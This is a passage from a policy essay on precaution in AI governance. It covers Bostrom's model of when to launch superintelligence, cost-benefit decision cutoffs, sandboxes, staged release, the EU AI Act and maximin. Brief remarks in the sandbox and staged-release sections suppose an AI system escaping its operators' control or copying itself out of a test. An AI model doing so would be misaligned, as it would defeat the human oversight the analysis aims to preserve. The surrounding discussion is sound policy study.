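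### When to launch, for people alive today

Most of these critics doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely. But Bostrom, who became known partly for his warnings about superintelligence, argues that building it could be worthwhile even if the danger is considerable. He compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without the operation, whereas others have compared it to Russian roulette.

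His calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing, and would fall to 33 per cent if people gained only 20 extra years.

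Launching at once and never launching are not the only options, since researchers may be able to make the system safer if they have more time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for another

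*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁ years.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year. If the risk is now 50 per cent, waiting a year removes about 5 percentage points of it, which is well worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year removes only one point and is no longer worth it. The formula puts the turning point at about 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a range of assumptions:

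| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

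Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves nothing, they gain nothing by waiting. At a risk of 99 per cent with no progress at all, the model recommends never launching. (One printed figure seems to be a mistake. For a risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the paper repeats the 14.3 years it gives for 80 per cent, but the formula gives about 31.)

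The best delay can depend quite heavily on what people value. With a risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best delay 4.4 years, after which the risk is still 48 per cent.

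Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant pace. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and to slow down as they use up the easier ideas. In one scenario, such a system is five years away. If a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best plan is to develop the system as planned and then wait 1.3 years before releasing it widely. If developers could speed up, they should skip the five years and still take the 1.3-year pause. The pause would then come later than most people who call for one want.

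With safety tests, a developer can launch if the system passes and wait if it fails, instead of fixing the launch date in advance. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. A strong precautionary principle also makes permission to launch depend on evidence, but it would forbid a launch with a 17 per cent chance of killing everyone.

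### How far to trust the calculation

The death rate in the model is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year does produce an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die old, so fewer will die in the next few years than a constant rate implies. With about 8 billion people alive, 62 million deaths a year is a rate of less than 0.8 per cent. Putting that rate into Bostrom's formula, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, lowers the level to which risk should fall before launch from about 19 to about 6 per cent. A present risk of 20 per cent would then justify waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months. The death rate would rise somewhat as today's population aged, so these figures are approximate.

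The two published versions of Bostrom's paper also differ on whether it is "clear" or only "plausible" that people alive today will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. "Plausible" seems the better word.

An average also hides conflicts of interest. Old and sick people have little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while young and healthy people can wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier. He acknowledges that the best date would be much later if dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it adds little. He rejects this view because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

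The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that nobody has asked the people concerned. He suspects that most would refuse a chance of living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying in an AI catastrophe. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. A reader's comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that the paper's surgery comparison counts against it, because a surgeon would ask the patient, while the paper's planner adds up years of life and decides without asking. The comment adds that people want things the sum leaves out, such as happy lives for their children.

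These objections are fair but incomplete, because a moratorium also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would have preferred the gamble. Consent is a reason to put the decision to the public, but it doesn't settle what the public should choose.

### If future generations count

The calculation changes most if it includes people who have not been born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces much of the case for delay to Bostrom's own earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

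Bostrom's 2026 paper does not calculate delays of this kind. He had planned to include them but left them for later work because the paper was already long. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a simple way to estimate them. It assumes that the only danger in waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. The model implies that people should keep waiting as long as a year of safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the other dangers lower the chance of surviving that year.

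If everything except AI carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, and safety research again reduces the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, then under Binder's rule humanity should wait until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. This takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table, and about 38 years from 50 per cent, compared with 9.4 years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative, and a higher one would shorten the wait.

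Binder found, to his surprise, that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity, so counting future generations does not mean demanding certainty. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques could then encourage them to launch sooner, so the danger to humanity might not fall.

### Limiting the principle to catastrophes

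Defenders of precaution can avoid much of the contradiction by applying the principle only to catastrophes. Line 4 of the argument is that a restriction threatens serious harm, but a late treatment or a lost business is serious without being catastrophic. A government could then refuse the training because of a possible AI catastrophe, and the principle would not also condemn the refusal for the ordinary benefits forgone. Sunstein himself proposed a limited principle against catastrophe in *Laws of Fear*.

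Some of the critics accept such an exception. Castro and McLaughlin think precaution makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. CEI wants governments to prioritize existential risks once someone has shown that the danger is large enough. Thierer would allow the most extreme controls for harms that meet conditions such as being highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he includes autonomous weapons. Read literally, his list would cover an improbable catastrophe, although elsewhere he wants those who raise a risk to prove it.

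They disagree, however, about what belongs in the exception. Thierer would restrict autonomous weapons, while Castro and McLaughlin oppose a ban because it would slow research with civilian uses. Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops but not to a modest amount of nuclear power. Castro and McLaughlin, by contrast, cite bans on modified crops as an example of the damage precaution does, pointing to higher food prices and thousands of deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. Restricting the principle to catastrophes helps only if people can agree on which threats are catastrophic.

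It also does not remove every conflict, because some restrictions might lead to catastrophe. A national ban could leave superintelligence to a reckless rival, and a world government strong enough to enforce a permanent ban might be impossible to remove. Nobody can rule these outcomes out, so Manson's objection still applies if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle. Defenders therefore have to limit the principle to credible threats, and apply the same test to the dangers of the restrictions they propose.

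### Steel's consistency condition

The philosopher Daniel Steel made this requirement explicit in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He divides each version of the principle into much the same three parts as Manson does. He holds that a version may recommend a remedy only if that version would not also recommend against it. Among the remedies that pass this test, a government should prefer the less costly ones.

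One version of the precautionary principle applies to global catastrophe and requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. If a government accepts that uncontrolled AI meets this standard, it might consider three remedies. The principle may condemn a ban in one country, if there is a plausible route from the ban to a catastrophe caused by a rival. It may also condemn a permanent worldwide ban with intrusive inspections, because of the danger of tyranny. The third remedy is a temporary agreement in which two leading countries suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Bostrom himself suggests something like this. It is much harder to find a plausible route from such an agreement to the end of humanity, so the same version of the principle could recommend the agreement without also condemning it.

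Steel's condition defeats the claim that every strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. The six-line argument assumes that a government can only permit or prohibit, and that both choices threaten harm that the principle covers. When several remedies are available, some may meet the condition even if others fail it.

Defenders of the strong principle can then no longer put the entire burden of proof on the developer, because they have to investigate what their own remedy might do and judge it by the standard they apply to AI. If they lower the standard of evidence to cover more dangers, fewer remedies will pass. If they limit the principle to global catastrophes, they can consistently choose a remedy that allows 620,000 deaths, since this is not a global catastrophe. The preference for less costly remedies helps a little, but it sets no limit on such deaths.

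### Whether a delay can be made good

Arbel and colleagues give the usual answer to this last difficulty, that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If the danger proves to be a false alarm, people can resume the training and get the treatments a few years late.

Humanity can catch up after a delay, but the patients who die during it can't. Someone who dies in 2030 gains nothing from a cure that arrives in 2035, and her death is as irreversible for her as extinction would be. When defenders of delay say that "we" can catch up later, they mean a group whose members will have changed. Anyone who cares only about the species can accept that, but a government that owes something to the people it governs now can't treat their deaths as a temporary setback.

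Even humanity can recover from a delay only if the delay ends. Bostrom suggests that a short moratorium could become permanent, because the people who decide each time whether to end it may have their own reasons to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent this while several countries can build such systems, so the danger is greater under a single international authority. A pause can also raise the risk if chips and algorithms keep improving during it and developers make a sudden leap when it ends.

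A delay also has to produce some safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which researchers study safety before development continues. The pause is worthwhile if it removes more future danger than people face while it lasts. What researchers learn may become less useful as systems grow more capable. If half of it survives each unit of progress in capability, only a quarter is left after two units. An early pause protects people from earlier hazards, while a later one may teach researchers more, because they can study stronger models, and leaves less time for the knowledge to go out of date, so neither is always better.

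Delay and extinction would both involve irreversible deaths, but extinction would involve far more. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 8 per cent of everyone alive. Superintelligence could not have saved more than that, and would probably have saved far fewer. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, and counting each life equally, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if superintelligence could have prevented only some of the deaths, or if future generations count.

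Delay can still be justified on these terms, but the argument for it differs from the one the strong principle offered. The government cannot refuse the training merely because the company has failed to prove it safe. It also needs some reason to think that the delay will make the system safer, and by enough to justify the deaths of people who might otherwise have lived. If a pause goes on for years without such progress, the argument for continuing it weakens, even though the system is still as dangerous as when the pause began.

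## Weak precaution and the comparison of costs

Once a government asks whether a delay would save enough people to justify the deaths it causes, it has moved from the strong precautionary principle to the weak one, which requires comparing costs. Under the weak principle, scientific uncertainty is still no excuse for doing nothing, but any measure has to be worth its cost.

Under the Rio wording, measures must be "cost-effective", which could mean that they reach a fixed target at the lowest cost or that their benefits exceed their costs. The economist Kaivanto (2025) adopts the second meaning in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* and turns the weak principle into a cost-benefit calculation for AI.

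### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose testers examine the company's system and give it a danger score. The score is imperfect, so some harmless systems score high and some harmful ones score low. The government has to choose a cutoff, refusing systems that score above it and permitting those below. It can use signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, to find the cutoff that minimizes the expected cost of mistakes. The calculation needs three inputs.

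One is the cost of each of the four possible results:

| | The system is harmful | The system is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Government refuses | C_TP (correct refusal) | C_FP (false alarm) |
| Government permits | C_FN (missed danger) | C_TN (correct permission) |

Even correct decisions have costs. Refusing a harmful system deprives people of whatever good it would have done, and permitting a harmless one may put some people out of work. The calculation therefore uses differences in cost, where C_FP − C_TN is the extra cost of refusing a harmless system instead of permitting it, and C_FN − C_TP is the extra cost of permitting a harmful system instead of refusing it.

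The government also needs the base rates, which are the probabilities before testing that the system is harmless, P(H₀), or harmful, P(H₁). Finally, it needs to know how well the test separates the two kinds of system. Kaivanto measures this by the discriminability *d*′, the number of standard deviations between the average scores of harmful and harmless systems. If *d*′ is 0, the test is no better than tossing a coin. If it is 1, a harmful system will outscore a harmless one about 76 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, about 92 per cent.

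Let *l*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio of a score *x*, that is, how many times more probable the score is if the system is harmful than if it is harmless. The government should refuse when the expected cost of permitting is higher than the expected cost of refusing. The two are equal at the best cutoff, *x*∗, where

*l*(*x*∗) = [P(H₀) / P(H₁)] × [(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP)].

The right-hand side gets smaller as harm becomes more probable or a missed danger more costly, and the government then needs less evidence to refuse. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with harmless systems averaging 0 and harmful ones averaging *d*′, the cutoff is

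*x*∗ = ln *l*(*x*∗) / *d*′ + *d*′/2.

When both kinds of system are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the cutoff falls halfway between the two averages.

### Restrict, monitor or permit

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* describes regulators' choice as one between a red light and a green light. Kaivanto adds an amber light. If the best cutoff is so low that practically every system would score above it, testing cannot change the decision, so the government should restrict now. If the cutoff is so high that practically no system would reach it, the government should permit now. If the cutoff is in between, the score could change the decision, so the government should wait and monitor.

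The phrase "practically every system" needs a numerical threshold. Kaivanto squares the share of harmless systems that would pass the test and the share of harmful systems that would pass it, adds the squares, and takes the square root. In the paper's illustration, the government restricts at once if the result is below 0.004. The rule for permitting at once is the same, except that it uses the shares that would fail.

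Suppose *d*′ is 1, the chance of harm is 1 per cent, and a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff is then the odds that a system is harmless, 0.99/0.01 = 99, divided by 1,000, or 0.099. Its natural logarithm is −2.31, and adding half of *d*′ puts the cutoff at about −1.81. About 3.5 per cent of harmless systems and 0.25 per cent of harmful ones would score below this and pass. The overall share that passes is about 0.035, well above the tolerance of 0.004, so the case is in the monitoring zone. The government should restrict without waiting for a test only if a missed danger is at least about 2,300 times as bad as a false alarm.

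Monitoring is strict in this case, because the government would refuse more than 96 per cent of harmless systems and permit the training only after an exceptionally reassuring score. Without any test it should refuse, because permitting has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for refusing. Testing reduces the 0.99 to about 0.98, so a test is not worth running if it costs more than about 1 per cent of the cost of a false alarm. Kaivanto's model has a single decision date and does not cover what happens to the training while officials wait. With these numbers, they should hold it back until the score arrives.

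The decision also depends on the tolerance. In the same example, a government with a tolerance of 0.04 instead of 0.004 would restrict at once, and the theory does not show which figure is right.

The quality of the test has a larger effect. Keeping the chance of harm at 1 per cent and the tolerance at 0.004, Kaivanto's formulas give these limits for how many times as costly a missed danger is as a false alarm:

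| Discriminability *d*′ | Permit now | Wait and monitor | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 99 | Never | Above 99 |
| 0.2 | Below about 57 | 57 to 170 | Above about 170 |
| 0.5 | Below about 23 | 23 to 420 | Above about 420 |
| 1 | Below about 4 | 4 to 2,300 | Above about 2,300 |
| 2 | Below about 0.07 | 0.07 to 147,000 | Above about 147,000 |

Better science gives the government more to gain from waiting for a test result, so both immediate restriction and immediate permission become rarer. If the test is poor, the government should act on what it already believes.

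Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates about AI become polarised. For someone who does not trust the testers, *d*′ is effectively zero and the monitoring zone disappears. People who put the cost of a missed danger just above the dividing line will then want to shut development down, while those who put it just below will want no restrictions, even though their estimates are almost the same.

The chance of harm matters just as much. If it were one in 10,000 instead of 1 per cent, with everything else as in the example, the cutoff would rise from −1.81 to about 2.80. The government would then refuse fewer than 4 per cent of harmful systems. Two experts who agree about the test and the costs could therefore give nearly opposite advice if one thinks harm is 100 times as likely as the other does.

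### Which restriction, and what it does

The losses from false alarms and missed dangers would differ between a ban, a limit on the number of users and a duty to report test results. Kaivanto therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether precaution is justified without first specifying the precaution.

This also lets defenders of the weak principle answer the complaint that restrictions create their own risks. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with compounds that did little or no damage to ozone. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost several times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto would add such side effects to the cost of restricting, whether or not the restriction proves necessary.

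In the training example, suppose a refusal might strengthen a reckless rival, and that this risk is as bad as a false alarm. The extra loss from refusing a harmless system doubles from 1 to 2, and the extra loss from permitting a harmful one falls from 1,000 to 999. A missed danger is now only about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cutoff rises from −1.81 to −1.12. The risk from the rival weakens the case for refusal without cancelling it, whereas under a strong principle the same risk could seem to forbid refusal altogether.

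If several restrictions pass Kaivanto's test for immediate action, the government should add up all the benefits and costs of each, including the cost of carrying it out, and choose the one with the largest net benefit. If none has a positive net benefit, it should adopt none. Combinations need their own estimates, because two measures together may cost more or less than the sum of their separate costs.

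### The innovation principle

The European Risk Forum, an industry group now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, began promoting the innovation principle in 2013. It wanted European Union institutions to ensure that their proposals' impact on innovation was "fully assessed and addressed". Some critics regard the principle as a lobbying device for neutralising precaution. According to Kaivanto, a cautious reader can take the innovation principle to require only that officials count everything people lose when a useful technology does not spread. The weak precautionary principle requires the same, since nobody can tell whether a measure is worth taking without counting the benefits it would forgo.

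On this reading, the two weak principles are parts of one calculation. Under the weak precautionary principle, unsettled science alone is not a reason for officials to delay a restriction, and under the weak innovation principle it is not a reason to delay permission. The two principles cannot conflict in the same case, because a cutoff cannot be both extremely low and extremely high.

But "fully addressed" could also mean that no rule may harm innovation at all. Kaivanto compares this to a protected value, something a person won't trade for any amount of anything else. Someone who holds every species sacred, for example, would think no economic gain could justify losing one. In the formula, losing something protected in this way has infinite cost. If only a missed danger has infinite cost, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is zero and the government must always restrict; if only a false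 alarm does, the government must always permit. If both do, the formula becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Kaivanto places the strong precautionary principle on one side of this conflict and Castro and McLaughlin's version of the innovation principle on the other. This is a little unfair to some defenders of the strong principle. Arbel and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, but they would let a licensing authority approve valuable, low-risk systems, so they accept trade-offs. The idea of infinite costs fits Blackwelder's super-strong version and the argument from ruin much better.

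The European Commission applies the innovation principle to its AI proposals, though the EU has no agreed definition of it. OECD's *The PP and innovation* takes a view similar to Kaivanto's but more qualified, concluding that regulators can overcome the tension between precaution and innovation "at least to a certain extent".

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with limits on its length and number of participants. The regulator may relax some rules during the trial, and both the regulator and the firm learn how the product behaves. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide, many for financial technology. That year, Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices.

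Kaivanto argues that sandboxes apply the weak principle. Because few people use the product during the trial, a missed danger does less harm, which helps keep the decision in the monitoring zone. The trial also improves *d*′ because regulators learn how to tell good products from bad ones. When it ends, they can permit the product, restrict it or ask the firm to change it.

This works best when officials know what the product is for. A hospital testing an AI system for reading X-rays can list the likely mistakes and estimate their costs. A general-purpose model can write a letter, make a telephone call or help someone break into a computer, and it may do different things for careless users, careful ones and criminals. People can also combine it with other tools or run a copy in another country. Nobody can list all these uses, so officials can't estimate the four costs. Kaivanto concludes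 that sandboxes for general-purpose models would need another justification, and in 2025 found no sandbox that explicitly included them.

A sandbox may also fail to contain the harm from the most dangerous systems. A faulty X-ray reader can injure only the patients in the trial, but a system capable of escaping its operators' control might do so as easily with a hundred users as with a hundred million.

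### The value of keeping a choice open

Many decisions about AI can wait until people know more, and waiting has a value that a simple comparison of costs can miss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wilderness. If people preserve the land, they can still build on it later if it turns out to have little value as wilderness, but once they build, they cannot get the wilderness back if it turns out to have been precious. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value".

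Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is similar because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring a gain of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful, and there is a one in five chance that it is harmful. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose researchers could find out within a year whether the model is harmful, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. Waiting and then publishing only if the model is harmless would have an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

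Kaivanto includes this value in the cost of a missed danger, because permitting the activity by mistake also gives up the chance to decide with better information. Waiting is worthwhile only if it teaches people something. If the year's research settled nothing, publishing at the end of it would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, less than publishing at once.

Christian Gollier and co-authors extended the idea in 2000 to harms that build up over time, such as pollution. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits, even though people usually treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. The result holds if people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain, is at least twice as strong as their aversion to risk. Otherwise it requires particular assumptions about the risks.

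Whether to delay AI depends heavily on how people learn about its risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, contrast two earlier models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about disasters over time whether or not they use AI, so there is a reason to delay. In Gans's model, people learn by using AI, which can justify spreading it faster if they can still withdraw it. AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study a model's dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but they may discover how it affects elections or schools only after many people have used it.

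### Releasing in two stages

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning in a rule for releasing AI systems. Their model has one developer and two periods. Each additional user benefits from the system but does a little harm to everyone else, for example by spreading false information. Nobody knows how large this harm is. The developer tends to be more optimistic about it than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

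In the first period, the regulator compares the expected benefit of one more user with the expected harm that user would do to everyone. If the benefit is at least as large, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it permits only a beta test on a limited number of people. In the second period, it approves a full release or orders a withdrawal based on the test results.

Suppose each user would gain €100 from a system, and the expected harm to everyone from one more user is €150. The regulator allows only a test. If the results reduce the expected harm to €60, everyone can have the system. If the expected harm stays above €100, the developer must withdraw the system. The test should be larger when the information is worth more, and smaller when the expected harm to society is higher.

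Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can tax the developer for the harm it causes and let it decide when to release, provided the two agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little in damages and releases too much. The tax deters it even less if the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. A tax paid in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can enforce it without knowing what the developer believes.

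The rule is precautionary, but as long as a release can be reversed, it never bars a system before it has been tested. In the model, a very small test risks almost no harm and might reveal something useful, so some testing is always worthwhile. This conclusion depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of users. The paper allows the harm to be catastrophic, but still assumes that a test on a few people would cause only a small fraction of it. That assumption is plausible for fraud or political polarisation, but much less plausible for a system that could copy itself out of the test.

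In the paper's model, irreversible release is a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then decides without a test, permitting the system if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. This leaves out the point Arrow and Fisher considered most important, that learning is especially valuable before an irreversible step. If a developer can end a small test but not a general release, testing first could still be the best policy.

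Some developers already release AI systems in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. In their model the regulator sets the size of the test and decides what happens afterwards, whereas Anthropic chose to limit its own release.

### The weak principle in European law

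The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official account of how a government might apply precaution while counting its costs. The Commission says officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and identify what remains uncertain at each stage. They may rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which the Commission calls a political judgement. They can legitimately respond by doing nothing, funding research or warning the public.

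If officials act, the measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and should not aim for zero risk. It should be consistent with how they treat similar risks, and they should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. Besides economic effects, this comparison includes whether the public accepts the measure, and public health carries more weight than economic considerations. This extra weight is compatible with Kaivanto's model if it is finite. Officials should review the measure as the science develops, but may keep it while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

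The Commission accepts that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and putting this burden on producers is the central demand of the strong principle. The Commission lets officials extend it to other producers in particular cases but rejects it as a general rule.

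The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar structure. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, prohibits some uses of AI outright, and requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. They argue that the Act intervenes early enough to prevent harm and remains flexible enough for innovation to continue. Firms can also benefit from legal certainty and consumer trust, which is a reason not to assume that every duty hinders innovation.

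In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will follow in 2028. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

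This postponement does not break the weak principle, because scientific uncertainty was not the reason for it. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the delay was meant to give officials time to complete technical standards and guidelines and set up national authorities before enforcement begins. This can be a good reason, since a rule that nobody knows how to follow may protect few people and cost firms a lot. Officials have to weigh it against 16 more months of hiring and credit decisions by systems without the new safeguards. Harms from such decisions are frequent and evidence about them is available, so officials could at least estimate how much harm the delay does.

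### Whether the weak principle is trivial

The usual complaint about the weak principle is that almost nobody denies it. Few people would openly say that governments should ignore every danger until scientists are certain. In 2015 the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that most experts agreed that precaution did not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof, but that they disagreed on how to decide when to apply it. The principle may therefore seem to add nothing, since people can all accept it and still disagree about what to do.

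However, some people deny the weak principle. Castro and McLaughlin argue that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. If "speculative" just means unproven, the weak principle rules out this reasoning. CEI's requirement that officials first show that a problem exists also conflicts with the principle, at least for harms that have not happened yet.

Officials can also violate the principle unintentionally by borrowing a standard of evidence from science. Researchers in many fields report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Kaivanto traces this convention to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who thought 5 per cent a convenient limit and printed tables with only a few such percentages. The convention does not account for the consequences of being wrong. In the training example, a government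 that accepted false alarms for only 5 per cent of harmless systems would put its cutoff at about 1.64. It would then permit 74 per cent of harmful systems, and its expected costs would be more than seven times as high as with the best cutoff.

Kaivanto therefore describes the precautionary principle as a "patch", in the software sense, for the mismatch between fixed scientific standards and decisions whose costs vary. If scientists reported probabilities instead of passing or failing each result, and governments combined those probabilities with the costs, nobody would need the patch. The charge of triviality is fair for a government that already decides this way, but few governments do.

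A more serious weakness is that the principle does not supply figures for the costs, the quality of the tests or the tolerance, and Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups will dispute them. A company can accept the weak principle and still avoid restriction by putting a low enough figure on the harm. The calculation at least shows how far the figures would have to move to change the decision. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm and no test is available, the government should refuse the training whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 1,000, so the company would have to argue that the chance is lower.

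## Maximin, or avoiding the worst case

The weak principle's calculation requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of harm. A government cannot do this calculation if the company puts the probability at one in 10,000, its critics put it at one in ten, and nobody has a record of similar systems to check either figure against. Maximin is a rule for such decisions. It requires listing the possible outcomes and judging which are worse, but not estimating their probabilities.

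### Choosing the least bad worst case

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1930s and 1940s. Suppose a government has several options, and the world may turn out to be in any of several states. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of option *a* in state *s*. The worst that can happen under an option is its lowest payoff in any state,

*m*(*a*) = min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*),

and the government should choose the option with the highest *m*(*a*). The name is short for maximizing the minimum. A government that follows the rule behaves as if it were playing against an opponent who sees its choice and then picks the state that will hurt it most.

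In the training decision, the government could let the company proceed, let it train under safeguards such as outside testing and a limited release, or order a pause. The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates, and 0 means life goes on much as it does today.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 |
| Safeguards | −60 | +80 | −60 |
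| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pause has the least bad worst case, so under maximin the government pauses.

The rule uses only the ranking of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. The government would still pause if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100, or if the worst result under safeguards were −1 instead of −60.

Someone willing to use probabilities would compare expected payoffs instead. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected payoff is 100 − 1,100*p* for proceeding, 80 − 140*p* for safeguards and 0 for a pause. Proceeding is best if *p* is below about 2 per cent, safeguards are best between 2 and 57 per cent, and a pause is best above that. A government that pauses because of maximin therefore acts like one that thinks AI is more likely than not to be dangerous, even if it has no view on how likely that is.

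### Which worst cases count

The table assumes that nothing terrible can follow from a pause. But a halt might hand the lead to a reckless rival, or leave people without the means to stop a pandemic. Adding a state in which the halt itself leads to disaster gives this table, again with illustrative numbers:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | A halt leads to disaster | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
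| Proceed | −1,000 | +100 | +100 | −1,000 |
| Safeguards | −60 | +80 | +40 | −60 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Under maximin, the government should now choose safeguards. It has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. The recommendation changed only because someone added a disastrous halt to the list of possible outcomes, and nobody has shown that such a halt is likely.

Other additions can leave the government with no recommendation. Suppose there is also a state in which the system is so dangerous that safeguards do not work, so proceeding and safeguards both yield −1,000 and a pause yields 0. Every option then has a worst case of −1,000 and maximin cannot rank them, which is another form of the paralysis that Sunstein complained of.

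The government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs, and it would then pause. But if an official split the disastrous halt into two states, one with a reckless rival and one with a pandemic, pausing would have two payoffs of −1,000 and the government would choose safeguards instead. The choice should not depend this much on how finely people divide up the possibilities.

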